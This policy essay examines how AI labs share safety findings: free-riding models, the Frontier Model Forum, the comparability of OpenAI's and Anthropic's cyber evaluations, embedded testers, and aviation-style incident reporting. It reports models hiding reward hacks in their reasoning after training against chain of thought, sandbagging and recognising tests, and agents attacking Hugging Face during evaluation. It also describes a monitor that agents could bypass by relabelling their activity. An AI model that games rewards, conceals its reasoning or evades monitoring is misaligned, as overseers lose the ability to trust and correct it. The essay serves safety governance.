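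A German reform provided a second test. Germany barely enforced the EU rules until 2007, when it introduced a central register and escalating fines. Compliance rose from 5–10% of firms to more than 90%, and the accounts of over 900,000 firms became public for the first time. The researchers compared local markets with different shares of limited-liability firms, because the reform applied only to those firms. Here even total innovation spending fell, mainly in niche markets with only one or two firms, where few others could benefit from the published information.

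The study has important limits. The largest firms always had to report, so innovation may have shifted toward them because the rules targeted smaller firms. The survey also counts anything new to the firm as an innovation, including some changes of little value.

### Does the result apply to safety knowledge?

A firm that discloses its financial accounts can lose profits, because competitors learn where it makes them and can enter the same market. A lab that warns others about a dangerous training method loses no customers by doing so. It may even want rivals to have the warning, because a serious accident at one lab could lead to public anger and stricter laws for all of them.

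To include this benefit in the testing game, suppose each lab gains an extra 0.5 for every rival that learns the result. A published result is then worth 4 to each lab instead of 2, and the chance that no lab tests falls from 70% to 29%. Labs still free-ride, though less, because each gets the same benefit when another lab runs the test. The change has a larger effect on the decision to publish. A lab that has already tested now gains 2 by telling its four rivals, so it would publish without a mandate if it lost less than that by disclosing.

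Smaller accidents may reverse the incentive. Gordon and colleagues point out that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a reason not to help prevent it. A lab might welcome a competitor's embarrassing failure if it gained customers as a result, but fear a disaster that would damage the whole industry.

Some safety knowledge has commercial value. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model a better product, so a lab that had to publish the technique might invest less in developing it. Patents reward inventors for publishing, but they don't cover findings about a model's dangers.

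If the European pattern held for safety research, fewer labs would do it even if total spending stayed the same. Pooling would then be less useful, because a few large programs are less likely than many separate ones to make different mistakes. But unlike the European rules, the AI laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which can best afford to keep testing, and smaller labs can learn from what they publish.

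### The Frontier Model Forum as a club

Under the March 2025 agreement, the six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum share information only with one another, which reduces free-riding by companies outside the group.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of the three kinds of information the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities include ways to bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data. Threats include evidence about who is trying to steal or manipulate models. Dangerous capabilities include hacking, acting autonomously and helping to make biological weapons.

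Members may use the information for nine purposes, such as designing evaluations, improving monitoring, preparing for incidents, and creating training data that corrects a known safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum says the narrow scope helps it bring together the teams that work on each problem. It also says the first year of sharing helped produce practical resources for dealing with misuse.

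Labs in a club that exchanges results repeatedly may share what they would withhold in a single exchange. Suppose five labs face a new question in each round and take turns running the test. Each lab gains 2 in every round and gives up 1.5 every fifth round, for an average net gain of 1.7 per round, while a lab working alone nets 0.5. A member expelled for withholding results would therefore lose 1.2 per round. That is a strong reason to share, but only if the others can tell when a member is withholding results, and a member that reports nothing may have nothing to report. The Forum's account of the agreement does not mention a minimum contribution or a penalty for members that share too little.

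The Forum also leaves out some developers whose mistakes could hurt everyone, including xAI (now part of SpaceX), the chipmaker Nvidia and all Chinese developers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the leaders of xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The accord commits companies to internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that reviews the auditors' reports. These steps could help each company understand its own risks, but they do not give it access to other companies' findings. The Forum plans to extend its sharing to more AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

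### The limits set by antitrust law

Competition authorities have reason to watch any group of rival firms. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share security information partly because sharing softens price competition. When one firm commits to sharing before the other joins, this leads to a form of tacit collusion that raises both firms' profits. Their customers may get better security, but at higher prices.

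The Forum says it developed legal and technical arrangements that allow candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. The limits on what members may share and how they may use it should also help. A report on how to bypass a model's safeguards reveals little about prices or release dates. A forecast of the capabilities of a lab's next model is more sensitive, because rivals could use it to adjust their plans.

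Agreeing on who will do the testing could carry more antitrust risk than sharing the results. In the testing game, total costs are lowest when one lab tests and the other four rely on it, but if the labs arranged this themselves, competitors would be agreeing that four of them do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. If a regulator assigned the safety tests, the labs would not need to make such an agreement.

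### A lesson Google gave away

In October 2026 Google published a finding, useful to any AI developer, about a training mistake. During training, models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can often detect this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. A model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it still took one.

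The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

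Other labs had good reason to want this information. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Labs can use Google's figures to estimate how much damage the mistake can do without repeating it themselves.

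*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could have shared the finding only with other Forum members, but by publishing it, Google also reached xAI, Chinese developers and independent researchers.

Publishing the finding cost Google little money and did little harm to its reputation, because it had analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any model it had released. A lab might be less willing to publish a result that was expensive to produce, or one that exposed a flaw in a model its customers were using.

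## Whether evaluation results from different labs can be combined

Rival labs could use Google's finding directly. Most evaluation results are harder to reuse, because a score means little unless readers can compare it with another. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published results on the same two hacking tests, two days apart, but readers could not tell from them which company's model was better at hacking.

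Two labs' scores are comparable only if the labs set the same tasks, allow the same tools and computing budget, switch the same safeguards on or off, and count success in the same way. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, warns that a model's performance varies substantially with the prompts, tools and time it is given, and with the user's skill. Labs that want to reach the same verdict also need the same threshold for concern.

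### The same two tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offers to vetted users, and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model offered to the public with stricter safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3.

Both companies used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. For each flaw, the model can earn up to 16 flags for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. Both also used ExploitGym, which contains 869 known flaws and gives credit only for a complete attack.

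| | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How ExploitBench attempts count | Five attempts at each flaw, pooled | Mainly single attempts, averaged |
| ExploitBench result | 100% | 11.8 of 16 flags on average; complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs |
| ExploitGym budget | A limit on text produced, none on time | Two hours or six hours |
| Lab's verdict on hacking risk | Critical, above its "High" level | Tier 1, the lower of two |

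The labs' tasks match, but tests built from known flaws become less reliable over time because models may learn about the flaws in training. OpenAI warns that this may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built an internal version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The new version measures skill better but is less useful for comparing labs, because other labs have no published scores on it. Anthropic's model might also have seen some of the newer flaws, since its training data runs to June 2026.

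OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test in July when they attacked Hugging Face. METR found that OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, so failing those tasks may not mean a model lacks skill. OpenAI has since moved to an updated version that keeps the test environment offline.

Small changes in the budget also affect the scores. When the test software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying each time it stopped early, its ExploitBench average rose from 11.8 flags to 12.6. On ExploitGym, OpenAI capped the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, while Anthropic set a time limit. In two hours, a model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce 720,000, twice as many as one that writes 50 a second. Faster hardware could therefore raise a score under Anthropic's rule but not under OpenAI's. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android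 Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, but a reader cannot compare that figure with Anthropic's two-hour or six-hour results.

Safeguards affect test results because a model that refuses a task looks like one that cannot do it. In OpenAI's biology results, Astra scored 48% on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out refusals, Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. Anthropic switched off all safeguards for its hacking tests, which is right for judging the underlying model. But the results do not describe Fable 5.1, which usually passes flagged requests to an older model and so performs like that model on hacking tasks.

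The labs differ most in how they count success on ExploitBench. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Mythos 5.1 succeeded completely in 54% of single runs, but its score under OpenAI's rule depends on how those successes were distributed. Anthropic's 410 runs form 82 sets of five attempts at the same flaw. If the 222 successes fell in as few sets as possible, 45 sets (55%) would earn full credit. If they were spread evenly, every set would contain at least one, and Mythos 5.1 would score 100%, the same as Astra. Anthropic also reports a pooled score under nearly the same name as OpenAI's, but it pools three attempts instead of five.

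ExploitGym also needs a judge to decide whether a model used the intended flaw or a shortcut. Anthropic always had the model under test judge its own work. A model may miss a fault in its own work that another judge would catch, so two equally skilled models could get different scores.

### Two verdicts on hacking

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given a general goal. Anthropic places a model in its upper tier if it can run whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. A model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so the ratings alone don't show that Astra is the more dangerous of the two.

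The labs also relied on different evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. Anthropic's closest published tests were narrower. In one, Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks on Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, but it started from known crashes and the browser had no sandbox. In another, it searched for flaws in fully patched open-source software and earned the top score on 17 targets, out of roughly 830 starting points.

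Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a third measure, an estimate of how far a model could cut the cost of a major cyberattack. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* described an emerging industry consensus on the main cyber thresholds, but seven months later two Forum members still defined theirs differently. The problem extends beyond cyber thresholds. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

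Comparisons between two models from the same lab are more reliable. On an internal OpenAI test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through one. Mythos 5.1 produced working Firefox attacks in 98% of attempts, up from 88% for Mythos 5. A rival could conclude from the two system cards that both labs' models had improved and that ExploitBench had become too easy to separate the best ones. A regulator could conclude that both models needed strong safeguards. But neither the rival nor the regulator could rank the two models or estimate the gap between them.

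Two testers can seem to disagree even about the same model. Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that require a model to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two testers may have allowed different amounts of time or meant different things by "hardened", but OpenAI's Critical rating depends on whether a model can break into hardened targets.

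### What a reporting standard can fix

Some of these problems come from missing details, which labs could supply. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a checklist of 28 reporting criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). The criteria cover a test's purpose, how testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, the results, human scores for comparison, and the conclusions. The checklist applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks.

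*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently scored each criterion, the full group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment.

One of their cases shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers could not have known that it might be hiding an improvement.

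Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by one or more labs, and the other seven were met by none. No lab gave an example question, fully described how it had prompted and equipped the model, or said what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The best-documented single tests from OpenAI and Anthropic each met 11 criteria at least partly, and Google's best met five. Labs could therefore document their tests much better by adopting one another's practices.

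A checklist can show readers that labs ran their tests differently, but it does not remove the differences. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described their budgets and scoring rules in enough detail to show that their figures were not produced the same way. To combine the figures, someone would have to rerun the tests under one set of rules.

### Models that recognize a test

Even under identical rules, results would not be comparable if some models behave better when they recognize a test. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real tasks but never in tests they recognize. The first recognizes 20% of tests and the second recognizes 80%. Their measured rates of misbehavior would be 8% and 2%, so the second would look four times safer even though both misbehave equally often in real tasks.

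A reader who knew how often each model recognized a test could correct for this, but the correction is least reliable for the most capable models. Labs estimate that rate partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI stresses that its measure covers only what Astra writes down. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details, and it succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without being noticed. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming, but the company ranks the model among the best it has tested at controlling what its reasoning shows.

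Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A regulator that averaged several labs' reassuring results would need the same warning, because all the models could have the same undetected fault.

### Results that would help attackers

OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, their detailed configurations and the workings of the attacks, because many systems might still lack a fix. This is responsible, but the withheld details are part of some of the strongest evidence for the Critical rating. Without them, a rival cannot give its own model the same task and see whether it does as well. Some of the details may become safe to publish once the makers have fixed the flaws, but others, such as OpenAI's scenarios for biological attacks, may stay dangerous for years.

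Outside confirmation can partly make up for the details that labs withhold. Reed and colleagues counted a withheld detail as reported if the lab had a security reason for leaving it out and a third party vouched for it. OpenAI showed its biological scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback and validation. Such checks give readers a reason to trust a result, though they don't let a rival lab repeat the test. An evaluator with access to several labs' models could run the sensitive test on each and publish only the comparison.

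### Testers who work with several labs

Governments already do this kind of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by the time of the report they completed half on average. A single tester can measure such a trend far more easily than a reader can assemble it from system cards with changing rules. A lab cannot use the average to compare its own model with a rival's, but the institute's August incident report did allow such a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI.

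METR has gone further by working inside labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a first trial in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it entirely by changing one setting to relabel its activity. METR also found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. Outsiders who could only send questions to the model would have had little chance of finding either problem.

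METR then combined evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire on their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. METR counted 44 cases of agents knowingly doing something their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Asking every company the same questions makes their answers easier to compare than separate system cards, although METR still depended on the companies to answer fully.

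Results from METR's visits to individual labs are harder to combine. METR tested monitoring at Anthropic for three weeks and spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing one attack, so a reader cannot infer from the two reports which company monitors its agents better.

### How much an evaluator makes public

An evaluator inside a lab learns more than it can publish, so the terms of publication decide how much other labs gain. Charnock and colleagues set out four options:

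| What the evaluator publishes | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The lab faces no public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement that the review took place | Which lab, for what purpose and when | Readers may mistake the review for a good result |
| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limits and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
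| A detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence and open questions | More work, and a greater risk of exposing weaknesses |

Rival labs can learn much more from a detailed finding than from a summary. A summary might mention a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, while the detailed finding, that one setting could switch the monitoring off, gives every other lab something specific to check.

A contract can weaken any of these options. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the lab block the findings, leaving only the statement that a review took place. Labs may also have the right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting redactions to material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a lab could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. But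 "commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, including training methods that cause a danger.

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report let METR publish it without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell exactly where evidence is missing. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. They also recommend that redactions be narrow and that the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

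### One tester or several

A single tester makes labs easier to compare, but its mistakes affect every result. Suppose each tester has habits that push all its scores up or down by about 2 points, and chance adds an error of about 1 point to each score. Five labs' models take the test:

| Who runs the tests | Typical error in the gap between two labs | Typical error in the average of all five |
|---|---|---|
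| A different tester for each lab | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| One tester for all five labs | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Two testers, each testing all five labs | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

If one tester evaluates every lab, the shared error cancels when a reader subtracts one lab's score from another's, leaving only the two chance errors, which combine to √(1² + 1²) = 1.4. But the shared error remains in the average of the labs' scores, however many labs take part. One tester is therefore better for finding which lab is behind, while separate testers are better for judging how dangerous the models are overall.

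The shared error cancels only if it affects every model equally, and a tester that knows one company's tools well may get more out of that company's model. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the test designers' standard software instead of its own, which makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a model can do with better tools.

Shared errors have already occurred. Irregular's faulty test scenario affected models from three labs. OpenAI also found that the public grading software for another hacking test, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, so even a perfect model would have lost points. OpenAI improved the grading and reported the problem to the test's maintainer. Until other labs adopt the improvement, their scores on this test will contain an error that OpenAI's scores no longer have.

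Using two testers for every lab reduces both kinds of error in the example, but it takes ten rounds of testing instead of five. Few organizations have the skills to do this testing. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't guarantee two testers per lab, because each developer hires its own auditor. A regulator could get closer to this arrangement by having a second tester repeat only the tests that determine whether a model crosses a lab's threshold.

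## How a regulator turns separate reports into shared lessons

A regulator can turn separate reports into shared lessons by reading them quickly, removing whatever would expose the people who filed them, and sending the rest to those who can use it. US aviation has done this for fifty years. The AI laws require labs to file reports, but they don't require any agency to pass the lessons on to other labs.

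The aviation system began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots but had no way to share the details with pilots elsewhere.

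The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to fund a shared reporting system. The FAA recognized that pilots would hesitate to trust an agency that could also punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to run the system, which opened in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

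### What happens to a report at NASA

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send NASA a report about anything that seemed unsafe. Someone who has broken a rule also gets some protection by reporting. The FAA may still find that the person broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's license if four conditions hold, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

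- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and pick out those that need closer study. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the person who sent the report, which is possible only because the report arrives with a name. NASA later returns the part of the form that carries the name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original. It puts an edited version without identifying details into a public database.

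When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organization that can fix it, though NASA has no power to order the fix. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles International Airport responded to an alert about confusing taxiway markings by promising to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led an FAA office to discover that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern, and the office arranged to correct them.

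Most pilots never see these alerts and learn instead from the public database and a monthly newsletter, which retells selected incidents and typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year. NASA therefore uses the alerts to reach people who can remove a hazard, and the database and newsletter to reach people who might repeat a mistake. For many AI incidents these would be the same people, since each lab has to repair its own test environments and monitoring.

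The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that minor reports would bury serious ones is therefore reasonable, but in aviation, paid experts handle this problem by sorting the reports.

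The regulator does not always pay for enough expert reviewers. In an older InvestigateWest account, Linda Connell, then director of the reporting system, said that about ten part-time experts reviewed all the reports but fully processed only 20% of them. Funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

### Merging the airlines' own records

People can report only what they notice, but aircraft record speed, altitude and other data throughout each flight, which can reveal hazards that no crew recognized. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program to combine such data. It began with only a few airlines, according to the FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2021).

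Airlines were reluctant to let competitors or the regulator see their raw data. The program therefore has MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, hold the data with identifying details removed, according to ASIAS. Analysts can search across the airlines' data and combine the results with government records. Until 2008, no airline had a robust way to compare its safety measures with the industry's, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

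Combining the data helps most with rare events. The NBAA, a business aviation association, points out that many operators generate too little data to understand their own risks. If a dangerous event happens once in 100,000 flights, an airline with 20,000 flights a year would see it about once every five years and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together, 47 airlines of that size would see it about nine times a year. That many airlines had joined by April 2019, along with 88 business aircraft operators, according to NBAA (2019).

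Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* reports that the merged data had led to 19 safety improvements across the industry. NASA also credits its own reports with helping to shape several practices, including a 1981 rule against distracting the crew at critical stages of a flight. This is good reason to think that reports change what airlines do. It is much harder to establish how many accidents they prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same years. NASA calls the number unknowable.

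### What report counts cannot show

A fall in reports can mean that flying has become safer or that people have stopped reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects reports from charter and business flights, received 210 in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its possible explanations included winter weather at the start of the year, better training and a drop in participation, according to AIN (2025). AIN noted that reports to NASA remained high over the same period, which makes a drop in participation more likely.

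The fall from 210 to 146 reports could reflect fewer problems or less reporting. If crews always report half of what goes wrong, problems fell by 30%. If the number of problems stayed constant, the share that crews reported fell from 50% to 35%. The ACSF (2026) later concluded that its data can be used to direct attention to where risk is concentrated, but not yet to measure how much the risk has changed.

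Report counts are also hard to interpret without a denominator, such as the number of flights. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. When reports recovered in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but some of the increase must have come from people flying again.

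Incident rates for AI have to account for how thoroughly each lab searched. Suppose one lab reports four break-ins after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, and another reports none after checking a small sample. A table of incidents per lab would make the careful lab look worse and give every lab a reason to search less. A regulator could prevent this by requesting the number of runs searched and the search method with each incident report. Anthropic volunteered both in July 2026.

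US medical-device reporting shows that requiring reports and receiving a huge number of them do not solve these problems. Manufacturers have to report, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, about twenty times as many reports as NASA received in 2023. But the FDA warns that its reports cannot show how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the reports do not show how many devices are in use.

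For about two decades the FDA also let some manufacturers file summaries of familiar problems outside its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had filed more than a million reports this way since 2016, and the FDA ended the program later that year. A surgeon who checked the public database before choosing a surgical stapler could have seen only a small part of the problems reported with it. California's incident reports will be even less visible, because the public can't request any of them.

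### Hiding the source among a few developers

An AI regulator would find it harder to keep reports anonymous than NASA does, because it would have to hide a company among a handful rather than a pilot among hundreds of thousands. If five labs are equally likely to have had an incident, an outsider has a one in five chance of guessing which one did. A rival lab can rule itself out, so its chance is one in four, compared with one in 46 for an airline guessing among 47 airlines. If the alert mentions an outside tester that only three of the labs use, and the rival is one of them, the rival's chance rises to one in two.

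The other labs can also expose the source by denying involvement. An alert about an unnamed lab casts suspicion on all five, so each innocent lab gains by saying publicly that the incident was not its own. Once four have done so, everyone knows the fifth was the source. This is the unraveling argument again, and the source would lose the anonymity the regulator promised even if no one leaked a document.

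A regulator could respond by removing more detail, but then the alert would be less useful. The faulty test scenario that affected models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2026 is a good example. Suppose that only one lab had reported it, privately, and that the regulator was deciding what to tell the others:

| Version | What it would say | What another lab could do with it | Who could identify the source |
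|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A developer reported that a model gained unauthorized access to an outside system during testing. | Learn that this can happen | Nobody with confidence |
| Alert without names | An outside tester's environment was open to the internet, although the model had been told it was offline. An invented company name in the task matched a real website, and the model attacked it. | Search its records for contact with real addresses, and check the invented names in its own tests | The tester immediately, and perhaps its other clients |
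| Full report | The same, with the lab, model, tester, website, transcripts and security flaws. | Repeat the test on its own model, and ask the same tester to check past runs | Every reader |

The middle version would be enough to start a search like Anthropic's, but the summary would not, because a lab can't search for "unauthorized access" without knowing where to look. The full report would add the tester's name, which proved very important because OpenAI learned of its own case through Irregular's review of its logs. The regulator could get this benefit without publishing the name by privately asking the tester to warn its other clients, much as NASA sends an alert about a taxiway to the airport concerned.

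Pilots are also protected by a waiver of penalties, not just by anonymity, and a waiver would work as well with five companies as with fifty. An AI regulator could therefore name the lab but promise not to fine it if it reports honestly and promptly. GovAI has proposed testing safe harbors, which is a similar approach. A waiver would not protect a lab from lawsuits or bad publicity, so some labs would still prefer not to report.

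Aviation's conditions for the waiver would need some adjustment for AI. Anthropic published its first three break-ins within a week of finding them, so it would have met a ten-day deadline. OpenAI's case would be harder, because the deadline runs from when someone should have known, and some of its staff saw warning signs in May. The waiver also excludes accidents and crimes, so a similar rule for AI would have to specify whether a break-in that no employee intended counts as either one.

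The MITRE arrangement avoids the problem of names in a different way. An independent custodian could run the same search on every lab's records and publish only the total, for example that nine runs across five labs had reached real systems. Even a total can reveal something about other labs, since a lab that knows it had six of the nine can work out that the other four had three between them. The search would also work only if every lab kept similar records. GovAI's recommendation to specify which data developers must preserve could help with that.

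An employee's identity is easier to conceal than a company's. A lab with thousands of staff could let them report to an outside body on NASA's model, and the regulator would then learn of problems that executives had not recognized or had decided not to report. But a report about a small project would still narrow the possible sources to the few people working on it.

### Whether California's summary is fast and specific enough

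The first anonymized yearly summary from California's Office of Emergency Services is due in January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports lists none filed so far.

A yearly summary can come too late to prevent the same mistake from recurring. If incidents are spread evenly over the year, they wait six months on average to appear in it. The TWA crew needed a warning within six weeks, and only about 12% of incidents would appear that soon. NASA's analysts, by contrast, screen a report within five working days.

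The summary will probably also be too vague to act on. Aggregation works when there are many similar reports, but California may receive very few because its threshold for harm is high. If the office receives only one, it must choose between a sentence that gives other labs almost no information and a description that reveals the source. Legislators could still use the summary to judge whether the threshold is too high, since a total of zero after the summer of 2026 would be hard to explain any other way.

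It would be better for the office to keep the yearly summary for legislators and separately send labs short alerts whenever a report describes a problem they might share. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as running one way, from companies to an authority, and information sharing as running in several directions. An alert would pass on what one company reported to others that could use it, although SB 53 does not name other developers among those who may receive what the office learns.

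The number of staff an agency needs depends heavily on what labs must report. At NASA's 2023 rate of 408 reports per working day, all the runs that Anthropic searched in July would take about 346 working days, while the six that ended in a break-in would take a few minutes. The number of reports is therefore unlikely to be the difficulty under California's current threshold.

Expertise is more likely to be scarce. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics who can tell when an account does not make sense. The equivalent for AI would be people who have run evaluations and read agents' transcripts. They might have questioned Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents, which the company later corrected. It is unclear how many such people work at the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates responses to fires, floods and earthquakes.

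The Frontier Model Forum recommends building the capacity to respond alongside the duty to report. GovAI would go further than NASA's system by making developers plan how to fix each failure and having someone check that they did. NASA can rely on the FAA to act on many of its alerts, but California would have no such agency to act on an alert about a flawed test environment.

### Two reports of weak cryptography

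In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately reported weaknesses to the US government in some of the widely used cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement of December 5 said that researchers at each company had made their discoveries while testing unreleased models, and that both companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not publish their methods, the algorithms affected or the exact dates of discovery.

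An authority with both reports can learn things that neither lab could learn from its own. One is whether the findings confirm each other. Another is roughly how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, which biologists estimate for animal populations with a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one lab finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists. If the labs searched independently, the share of the second lab's findings that the first also found, m/b, should be about the same as the share of all N weaknesses that the first lab found, a/N. So

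N = ab/m.

If one lab found 10 weaknesses and another found 8, with 4 in common, there are probably about 20 in total. Together the labs know of 14, which leaves about 6 unfound. If they had only one in common, the estimate would rise to 80, leaving 63 unfound. Models trained in similar ways tend to find the same weaknesses, so the true total is likely to be higher than these estimates.

The labs have not said how many weaknesses they found or whether any were the same, so outsiders can't do this calculation. But either answer would be a reason to hurry, because a foreign lab could probably also find a weakness that both labs found within months, and if the two labs found different ones, there are probably more to find. The joint statement includes a warning that "American labs are not the only research labs".

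The government's first public warning left out almost all the detail. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It attributed the discoveries only to AI companies. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

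Two days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography, one of which described a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the other three support the security of such systems. The NSA's warning did not refer to this research, but that was unclear when it came out, as Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*. Because there were so few possible sources, readers suspected the obvious company and connected the warning with the wrong discovery.

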